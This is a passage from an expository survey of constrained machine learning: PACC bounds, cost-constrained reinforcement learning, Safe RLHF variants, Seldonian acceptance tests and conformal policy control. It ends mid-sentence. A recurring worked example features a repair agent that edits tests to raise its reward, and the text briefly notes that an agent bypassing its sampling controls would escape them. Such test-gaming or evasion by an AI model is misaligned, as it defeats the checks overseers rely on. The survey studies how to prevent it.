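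Their paper measures how far the dual solution can be from a usable model. It studies kernel methods, which build smooth functions from the training points, and allows more complex functions as the data grows. Under fairly general conditions, the learner then recovers the best achievable loss to any accuracy, without the fixed error ε₀. Finding a model that meets the requirements is harder, and depends on what the paper calls the closure–realisation gap.

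The three detectors illustrate this gap. At the best multiplier, mixtures of the lenient and strict detectors can have any average violation from −5 to +5 percentage points, but either detector alone gives only one of those two extremes. A violation of 0 is furthest from both extremes, 5 points from each, so the gap is 5 points.

When the gap is zero, Rahimi and colleagues obtain a full PACC guarantee. Otherwise, their bound on the violation shrinks only to the size of the gap. They construct a case with a gap of 1/4 in which two kinds of solution tie, and a learner that picks the wrong kind violates the requirement by 1/4 even with unlimited data.

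These guarantees also require the solutions found on samples to approach those of the true problem, and the amount of data needed depends on the unknown distribution. Rahimi and colleagues criticise the augmented Lagrangian because it requires curvature conditions and because α is difficult to tune, which can make the optimisation numerically unstable. Their approach avoids both problems but leaves a violation where the gap is positive.

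### Requirements on every example

As with the electric car's energy budget, a satisfactory average can hide failures. A detector that misses 5% of secrets might miss every access key in one unusual format, if such keys make up 5% of the total. A pointwise requirement demands instead that the loss stay below the level on every example that can occur, apart from a set with probability zero. (Requirements on sequences of actions raise further problems, which belong to reinforcement learning.)

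Dual ascent can handle pointwise requirements by giving each training example its own multiplier. Chamon and Ribeiro did this for a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Reversing the person's gender would have changed about 8% of the network's test predictions without constraints, but less than 1% with a pointwise requirement. The multipliers were largest for the people for whom the requirement was hardest to meet. People who were non-white, born outside the United States or married were over-represented in the fifth with the largest multipliers.

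*Feasible Learning* (2025) drops the main loss and requires only that the loss on each training example stay below a threshold. If no model can meet this requirement, it searches for the smallest relaxation that makes the problem solvable. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models using an augmented Lagrangian with a multiplier for each example.

A sample cannot show that a requirement holds everywhere. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of PACC learning in which the model must meet the requirement on at least a share 1 − ε of new data. Even this can take an enormous sample. In one of the paper's examples, the learner minimises (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. The right answer is 0, but the learner chooses the smallest x in its sample. If x is uniformly distributed, the smallest of 1,000 values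 is about 0.001. If the probability of a value below x is about e^(−1/x) near zero, the smallest of 1,000 values is about 0.14, and the smallest of a million is still about 0.07.

The best multiplier for an example is how much its requirement affects the achievable loss, divided by the probability of seeing that example. Learning is difficult when a multiplier is very large, because the example matters a great deal but hardly ever appears in a sample. The paper proves that the dual problem is learnable when the multipliers have an upper bound. For neural networks, the result for the model itself is again only near-PACC.

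If the multipliers have no natural bound, an engineer can cap them at a value γ. This is equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of γ per unit, and in practice few examples tend to violate the requirement. The cap makes learning easier, but it turns the requirement back into a fixed penalty for the hardest cases, so it is unsuitable for a company that cannot tolerate a single leaked key.

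The experiment in *Everywhere Learning* concerned coding tasks, though the model did not write code. It predicted whether a given team of language-model agents would solve a given task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, and the training data contained far fewer from HumanEval. Ordinary training did worse on HumanEval. The pointwise method gave the HumanEval examples larger multipliers, and with a cap of 1 it changed the results as follows:

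| Change relative to ordinary training | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The model became less confident on MBPP tasks but still classified almost as many correctly. Without the cap, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. A loss below 1.5 is a weak guarantee for any single prediction, because at 1.5 the model gives the right answer a probability of only 22%.

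## Reinforcement learning under a cost budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. Requirements are harder to meet for such an agent than for a detector of leaked secrets, because the agent's actions help determine the states it will face, while the detector's mistakes don't affect which messages arrive next. Changing the policy therefore changes the mix of situations over which any average is taken.

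The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost for each step and a budget d to the ordinary Markov decision process. The problem is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward and c is the cost. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as less than 0.01, so a discounted budget barely restrains violations late in a long run. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, defines the constraint with discounting but evaluates trained policies by their undiscounted costs.

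On the repair agent's difficult bugs, honest repairs earn 3 points on average and editing the test earns 10. Suppose the company assigns a cost of 1 to each repair that edits a test and limits the average cost per repair to a budget of 0.05. An agent that edits tests in a share p of its repairs earns 3 + 7p points on average, at an average cost of p. An agent that maximises reward uses up its budget whenever doing so increases its reward, so the best policy within the budget edits tests in exactly 5% of repairs and earns 3.35 points.

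### Multipliers and trust regions

Multiplier-based policy gradients apply dual ascent to this problem. After each batch of episodes, training makes actions more likely if they led to a higher-than-usual total of r − λc, then updates the multiplier λ. In the repair example, the objective for the policy is 3 + 7p − λ(p − 0.05), so training pushes p towards 1 while λ is below 7 and towards 0 while λ is above 7. As a result, p and λ tend to circle around the solution, p = 0.05 and λ = 7.

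The agent can exceed its budget during training, because the penalty weight λ rises only after the agent has done so. The standard guarantee covers an average of the policies from all training rounds, but operators usually deploy only the last one.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm of the same name for keeping every intermediate policy close to the budget. The difficulty, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, is that runs of the current policy πₖ cannot reveal the exact return or cost of a different policy π. The algorithm uses an estimate instead:

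L(π) = J(πₖ) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

J(πₖ) is the current policy's return. The states s come from πₖ and the actions a from π. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better a is in state s than what πₖ does there on average. A matching formula estimates the cost. Both estimates leave out the new states that π would reach, so they are accurate only for small changes to the policy. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those that have an estimated cost of at most d and lie in the trust region, the set of policies within a small distance δ of πₖ.

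After each such update, the true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in size, of the new policy's actions in any single state. Unlike the multiplier method, this gives some protection during training, but the bound is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows the policy to exceed the budget by 14. It also assumes that the algorithm solves each step exactly, whereas in practice it works with samples and approximations.

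### Benchmark results

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. They also tested PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that ignores costs. They trained each method for 500 million steps, usually ten times, and counted it as passing a setting if its average cost per episode stayed below 25.

| Method | Treatment of costs | Settings within budget | Settings with the highest reward within budget |
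|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with a more responsive controller | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |

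The plain multiplier method, PPOLag, stayed within the budget most reliably but seldom earned the highest reward. Its low rewards may partly reflect tuning. Reducing one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. A robot can also avoid most hazards with little loss in performance. In one recorded episode, a robot trained with CRPO did so and reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for unconstrained PPO. When the robots learned from camera images, however, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks.

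*RECREG* (2026) compares an augmented Lagrangian, which is a multiplier method, with shields, which block unsafe actions. On a navigation task, an unconstrained agent had a return of 22.2 and a violation rate of 5.6%. The augmented Lagrangian cut the violation rate to 1.1% and the return to 19.1. Two shielded agents had violation rates of 0.4% and 0.5%, with returns of 16.7 and 17.3. The paper suggests that fluctuating penalties made it harder for the augmented Lagrangian to reduce violations.

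### What an average budget permits

Suppose policy A has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 50 in one, while policy B has a cost of 1.1 in every episode.

| Measure of cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 10 | 1.1 |
| Worst episode | 50 | 1.1 |

If the budget limits average cost to 1, A passes and B fails. A limit on the 95th percentile gives the same result, because A's one bad episode lies above that percentile. Limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, reverses the result. CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, which average over all episodes but give more weight to high-cost ones. Tail measures need more data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 episodes is only ten episodes.

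PPOSauté, which Aivar Sootla and others introduced in 2022, aims for the strictest limit, a total cost that stays within budget with probability 1. It adds the remaining budget z to the state:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, starting from z₀ = d

The agent can then act more cautiously as z falls. If z reaches zero, a very large penalty replaces the reward. If the penalty is infinite, any policy with a positive chance of exhausting the budget has an infinite expected loss, so a policy with a finite expected loss exhausts it with probability zero. This holds only if costs are never negative, because a negative cost would restore some of the budget.

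Software has to use a finite penalty, so a 1% chance of running out of budget lowers the expected return by only a hundredth of that penalty. The extra reward from taking that risk may still outweigh the loss. In the CRAX tests, PPOSauté kept even its average cost within the budget in only a quarter of the settings, and on most tasks it behaved much like unconstrained PPO.

### Safe RLHF

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models follow people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, partly to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. In decision-process terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token.

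When a single score measures both helpfulness and safety, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other by an unknown amount. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore collected separate judgements and trained two models, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Both learn from comparisons. If people find response y more harmful than y′, training raises C(y) − C(y′). People also label each response as safe or unsafe, and training pushes C above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. The language model is then trained to maximise average R while keeping average C within a budget. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that this makes RLHF a constrained Markov decision process. Safe RLHF solves it with a Lagrange multiplier.

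The negative scores make the limit on the average easier to meet than in the robot tasks. If nine responses score −2 and one scores +15, the average is −0.3, which is within a budget of zero. Nine harmless answers about cooking could therefore offset one dangerous answer about explosives.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole cost distributions instead of average costs. They measure how far the new model lowers the cost at each percentile, relative to the original model, and require a weighted sum of these reductions to reach a set level. Putting all the weight on the highest percentiles gives a CVaR version. The sum ignores increases, so with equal weights, a model that lowers the cost by 20 at half of the percentiles reaches 10, the level used in the experiments, even if its worst 1% of responses become much worse. The guarantee of lower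 risk holds only if no percentile gets worse, and they report that this is typically close to true by the end of training.

In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, the CVaR version gave safe responses 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the cost model used in training. The CVaR version was less helpful, and, as expected, its average cost was higher and its tail cost lower. On a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

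### A fixed penalty and steadier updates

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a multiplier needs constant adjustment and guarantees the constraint only on average over training. They use a fixed weight λ on a rectified penalty, which is zero while the policy is within budget:

maximise E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0)

This avoids the failure of ordinary fixed weights in the three-detector example. When the penalty applies only to misses above 5%, the lenient detector scores 5w, the middle one 6 and the strict one 10. The middle detector therefore has the lowest score, and is selected, for any weight w above 1.2.

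If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum M, a weight of at least M/ε keeps the best policy's average cost at or below d + ε. A policy with a higher average cost would lose more than M and score below zero, while a policy within budget loses nothing and scores at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −M, the weight must be twice as large. The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, and it limits only the average cost, so policy A would still meet the limit.

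Pandit and colleagues chose the weight by experiment. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training) stayed unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 brought every response within the limit but made many of them less helpful. The method therefore still needs tuning, though not during training.

They also trained a new cost model directly on safe and unsafe labels. To separate the effects of the two changes, they asked people to judge four versions' responses to prompts from their own evaluation set.

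| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points, the new cost model alone raised it by 11, and the two together raised it by 30. Most of the benefit depended on the new cost model, which measures harm better.

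Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep the multiplier but change its update rule. They identify the problem as the circling seen in the repair example. In the simplest problem of this kind, one player changes x to raise the product xy while another changes y to lower it. Each simultaneous step of size α multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

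Their remedy extrapolates from the last two gradients, using 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ in place of the latest gradient gₜ. Suppose the average cost was 4 over budget in the last round and is 1 over budget now. The ordinary rule still raises λ, but the new rule uses 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and lowers it, which dampens the overshoot.

The paper proves that the last policy then converges to the solution if some policy meets every requirement by some margin, rewards are bounded, and the original model gives every possible response some minimum probability. For neural networks, it proves convergence only to a region around the solution, whose size depends on the approximation errors. This weakens the objection that multipliers can offer guarantees only on average. The supporting experiment is less informative, because Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose steps large enough to destabilise the ordinary method. It shows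 that the new rule works even with poor settings, but does not show that ordinary training fails when its settings are well chosen.

### Applying the budget at inference

An operator can also enforce a budget at inference, when the model generates text, without changing its parameters. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of tracking the remaining budget. The system samples several continuations at a time. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether each continuation will finish within budget and how useful the result will be. The search keeps the most promising continuations and heavily penalises those predicted to exceed the budget.

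The paper proves that an optimal policy with an infinite penalty stays within budget with probability 1, but the working system has a finite penalty, a limited number of samples and a fallible predictor. It kept 91.04% of responses within budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and all of them on Beaver-7B-v3. The proof does not yet extend to jailbreaks. It also requires costs that are never negative, so an operator would have to cut off the negative scores that Safe RLHF's cost model gives to safe text.

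Ji and colleagues criticise multipliers for balancing reward and safety poorly, and every multiplier-based search in their tests broke the constraint. But their perfect result came from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with a multiplier through Safe RLHF. The ranking was reversed in the robot benchmark, where the multiplier did far better than budget tracking.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calibrate a multiplier once on a small set of prompts. The language model then writes N responses to each new prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. Take three candidates:

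| Candidate | R | C | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but useful | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.4 | −7 |
| Balanced | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Very cautious | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |

The system picks the first candidate at λ = 0, the second at 0.6 and the third at 2. In the paper's theory, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the budget. This suggests that multiplier training is unstable because the policy and the multiplier change together, not because of the multiplier itself. The theory describes a smooth reweighting of all possible responses, and choosing the best of N samples only approximates this. For methods that steer the model one token at a time, the paper offers λ only as a heuristic.

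On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, calibration gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the budget, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods compared, according to both learned scoring models and GPT-4o-mini. The comparison did not include the rectified penalty, so it does not show which training method is better.

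### When the cost model is wrong

The main objection to using any of these methods on language models is that they control a cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. Pandit and colleagues ran Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. It seemed to react to alarming words, and gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A language model trained against such scores may learn to avoid alarming words rather than harmful responses.

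They attribute the errors to the number of comparisons. A set of k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the pressure to rank one safe response as more harmful than another could push the first one's score above zero. In their example, with two comparisons for each label and a safer alternative at −0.9, the best score for a safe response is about +0.1. But the loss that Safe RLHF uses, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes it, includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. The number of labels then grows with the number of comparisons, and the same calculation gives −0.45, which is on the safe side. This makes their explanation doubtful, though the errors are real.

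One remedy is to build a better cost model. A new one, trained on the same data, recognised 444 of the 466 safe responses and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones. But when it approved 898 responses from the team's own finished model, people judged 56 of them, or about 6%, to be unsafe. Such errors would remain even if every response met the budget. They would also remain under high-confidence versions of RLHF, because the statistical guarantee those versions give is about the cost model's scores.

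Another approach is to plan for errors in the measure. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst objective in a set of plausible ones, such as all those within a chosen distance of the estimate. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is the special case in which the set contains the possible multipliers. An operator could account for uncertainty about the cost model the same way. This protects only against errors the set covers, so the policy could still cause a type of harm that every candidate model omits.

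Researchers can also evaluate the results with an independent judge. When Chittepu and colleagues varied λ at inference, the learned models' safety scores changed greatly, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same method barely changed. They argue that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings both reflect a single judgment of overall quality, since the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much actual harm the larger λ prevented.

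The objection is weaker where software can measure the cost directly. A simulator can record every collision, and an operating system can log every write to the test folder. The repair company needs a learned cost model only for harms that no log captures, such as a misleading explanation of a bug.

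## Statistical tests before a trained model is accepted

Constrained training does not provide firm evidence that the finished model meets the requirement. Training may have stopped at a point where the model violates it, or the model may meet it on the training sample only by luck. An acceptance test measures the finished model on data that was not used in training, so the test's guarantee does not depend on how well training worked.

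Thomas, da Silva and colleagues built such a test into the learning algorithm itself in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called their framework Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a tolerated error rate δ and a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, scaled so that a model θ is acceptable when g(θ) ≤ 0. If a is the algorithm and D is its data, the algorithm must satisfy

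Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

If the data cannot support any model with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This is an acceptable result, and the company keeps its current model. For the repair agent, g could be the share of repairs that edit a test, minus 5%. The company only has to be able to recognise a test edit, and need not know in advance how often any particular model makes them.

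### What the error rate covers

Only the data in the formula is random. A given model either meets the requirement or does not, so δ describes the whole procedure rather than any one model. If a company repeated the procedure on many fresh datasets with δ = 0.05, it would release an unacceptable model in at most 5% of the repetitions.

A test that refuses about 95% of models slightly over the limit does not ensure that 95% of released models are acceptable. If the training method always produces such models, the test still accepts about 5% of them, and every model it accepts is unacceptable.

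Unlike a PACC learner, a Seldonian algorithm has no allowance ε for exceeding a limit. Its guarantee holds for any amount of data, but it might never return a model. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the definition but be useless, like the memory filter that rejects every entry.

### Splitting the data and testing the candidate

The algorithm first splits its data into two parts. Candidate selection uses one part to train a single model, searching for the best performance among models predicted to pass the safety test. Because the form of the test and the number of test samples are known in advance, candidate selection can leave a suitable margin. The safety test then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g, and the algorithm returns the model only if that bound is zero or less.

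With Student's t-test, the bound is

U = mean + t × s / √m

where m is the number of test samples, s is their standard deviation, and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05. Suppose the candidate's mean cost on the test samples is −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a limit of zero.

| Test samples | Margin for error | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.070 | +0.020 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | −0.019 | Accept |

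A test with few samples often rejects good models. If the true mean is −0.05, the model passes about 84% of the time with 1,000 samples but only about 32% with 200.

The t-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it does need a known range for the costs. If they lie between −1 and 1, the inequality gives an upper bound of +0.027 for the same 1,000 samples, so the model fails. With the same mean, the model would need about 2,400 samples to pass, compared with about 390 for the t-test.

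The t-test's approximation can fail badly for rare events. Suppose a model edits a test in 10% of its repairs, twice the 5% limit. It has a 12% chance of completing 20 trial repairs without an edit. If it does, the standard deviation and the t-test's upper bound are both zero, and the model passes. The chance of wrongly accepting this model is therefore at least 12%, instead of the intended 5%. Under an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, a model that makes no edits needs 59 repairs to pass.

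The guarantee also depends on keeping the test data out of candidate selection. Suppose that 20 models are all slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing through luck. If the company tests them all and releases any that passes, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent errors. Training on the test data is worse, because it amounts to comparing a huge number of models. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), shows that the error rate can then grow to δ times the number of possible models, up to a maximum of 1. A company that retrains after a refusal and reuses the same test data makes the same mistake. (Even with fresh data, errors accumulate over a series of updates.)

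Thomas and colleagues tested the framework by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. In a related task, they imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian classifiers reliably enforced all five.

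### Comparing a new policy with the current one

An operator may only want a new policy to be no worse than the one in use, a goal researchers call high-confidence policy improvement. The available data, however, come from the current policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the current one. A run that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times.

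Thomas and colleagues used this method to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. They required that a new dosing policy not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm, whose reward penalised low blood sugar, often proposed policies that did. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data.

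Later systems apply similar rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "safe" if it proposes a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ, and "semi-safe" if that guarantee relies on a false but reasonable assumption. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a driving agent adopts a candidate policy only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This rule does not account for error in that estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids the problem by calculating a lower bound on the difference in performance between the two policies. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its false acceptance rate stayed at or below 5%.

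### High-confidence RLHF

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added an acceptance test to Safe RLHF. During training, they require the cost model's average score plus an uncertainty margin to stay below the limit. They chose this margin by experiment and made it larger than a single t-test would need, because training repeatedly evaluates the model on the same data. They then test the finished model on prompts not used in training, using a t-test with δ = 0.1.

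The method was tested on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With the smallest, the whole procedure was run 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts. Every candidate passed the test and met the requirement on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But because every candidate passed, the experiment shows that the cautious training worked and provides little evidence about whether the test catches bad candidates.

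In a single run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they tried five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Model | Judged on | New method better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
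| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear. With only 100 prompts, the advantage in harmlessness is close to what chance could produce.

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts. Harmless responses can therefore offset a dangerous one, as in Safe RLHF, and the guarantee does not correct the cost model's errors. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the loss terms that tie Safe RLHF's scores to zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could make a passing model fail the test. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed relation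 to what people consider safe.

The statistical test itself doesn't require a learned score. The repair company could apply it to test edits, which its logs record directly.

### Conformal policy control

Rejecting a candidate model discards all of it, even if it is better than the old model in most situations and only slightly too risky overall. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the new policy may depart from a trusted older one. Its method is one of the conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold with a guarantee about the next case.

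If π₀ is the old policy and π₁ the new one, the method chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), β π₀(a))

The threshold β caps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. Suppose that, on one class of bugs, the old repair agent makes a careful repair 80% of the time, a quick patch 18% and a test edit 2%. The new agent's figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. With β = 1.5, the formula gives 0.30, 0.27 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 50%, 45% and 5%.

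| Threshold β | Careful repair | Quick patch | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (old policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 20 (new policy) | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The company does not know how much harm each threshold would allow, so it estimates this from the old policy's logs. It reweights each logged repair to reflect the capped policy, as in importance sampling. It then adds an imaginary repair with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight. Finally, it raises the threshold β from its safest value, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerated level α.

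Suppose the logs contain 1,000 repairs in the old policy's exact proportions, including 20 test edits, and α is 5%. At β = 1.5, each test edit has a weight of 2.5, and so does the imaginary repair. The estimated risk is (50 + 2.5) / (1,000 + 2.5), or 5.2%, which is above α. The search stops at a β of about 1.37, where the true rate of test edits is 4.8%.

Rejection sampling enforces the threshold when the agent acts. The system draws an action from the new policy and draws again if it rejects that action. At β = 1.5, it keeps every careful repair, 90% of quick patches and 7.5% of test edits, which produces the 50%, 45% and 5% in the table. The system doesn't have to recognise a test edit at this stage, because it holds back any action that the old policy rarely took, including useful new ones.

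Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the threshold changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 5.95% instead of 5%. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to calculate after several rounds of improvement, so the working system approximates them.

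The paper reports three main experiments:

- **Medical questions.** The task was to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers while limiting the share of remaining claims that were false. That share can rise when a stricter filter removes true claims, which breaks an assumption of earlier conformal methods. The new calibration method kept the share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment tested the calibration but did not control a policy.
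- **Choosing data to learn from.** A learner repeatedly chose new training records from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked some records as off limits. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of an unrestricted learner.
- **Designing sequences.** A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Policy control kept the rate near the chosen level. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

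The improvement in the last experiment came at tolerances far too loose for a safety limit. The experiments also don't show how well the method would work for a large model that writes long responses. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the old policy, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. A few logged responses could then dominate the risk estimate, which would force the threshold down towards the old policy.

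### Refusing a model or regulating it

Prinster and colleagues describe safety testing as certification and policy control as regulation. A safety test accepts or rejects a model, and an accepted model then runs on its own. Policy control can use a model that would fail the test, but the company must keep both policies available and calculate their probabilities each time the agent acts. The sampling software also becomes part of the trusted base, because an agent that could bypass it would act on the unrestricted policy.

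Policy control and safety tests also give different guarantees. With a 5% limit on test edits, policy control keeps the rate at about 5% on average across possible sets of calibration data. The rate could still be 4% for nine sets out of ten and 14% for the tenth. A safety test with δ = 0.05 would release a model over the limit at most 5% of the time, but it does not restrict how far over the limit that model could be. The safety test is the better choice where any breach of the limit is serious, although it needs more data or a wider margin.

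Both approaches depend on an acceptable fallback. A refusal is useful only if the company can keep using its current model, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that some applications have no such option. Policy control assumes that the old policy's risk is at most α. A company could combine the two by certifying one policy with a safety test and then using that policy to regulate its successors.

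### When the environment changes

Both guarantees assume that the agent will face the same mix of situations in use as in the data. Suppose a model edits tests when repairing 2% of ordinary bugs and 20% of difficult ones. If one bug in ten is difficult, the overall rate is 3.8%, and the model can pass a statistical test with a 5% limit. If three in ten are difficult, the rate rises to 7.4%, although the model has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may also rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which makes the prompts differ from the tested ones.

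Policy control keeps some protection after such a change, whereas an accepted model that runs alone has no comparable limit relative to its predecessor. In the example with β = 1.5, no action is more than 2.5 times as likely as under the old policy, since 1.5 / 0.60 = 2.5. The factor can be larger for bugs on which the two policies have less in common. This limit restricts the risk only relative to the old policy. If a change to the code made quick patches dangerous, the old agent would still use a quick patch in 18% of these repairs, and the regulated agent would use one in 45%.

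Researchers have extended the safety test to some kinds of change. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package, lists versions for environments that change over time, for cities with different demographics, and for training data that an attacker has corrupted. Each version drops the assumption that the environment stays the same and makes a narrower assumption about how it can change. For policy control, Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring incoming situations for signs of a shift and then recalibrating. Recalibration requires outcomes from the changed environment, so the agent may exceed its limit while the company collects them, unless the company returns to a policy that is still safe there.

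## Proving properties of a learned model

A statistical test's guarantee depends on the mix of situations in the test data. Verified learning avoids this dependence by proving that a trained network meets a requirement for every input in a stated region. The proof holds no matter how often each input occurs, as long as every input lies inside the region.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem. A program called a verifier tries to show that

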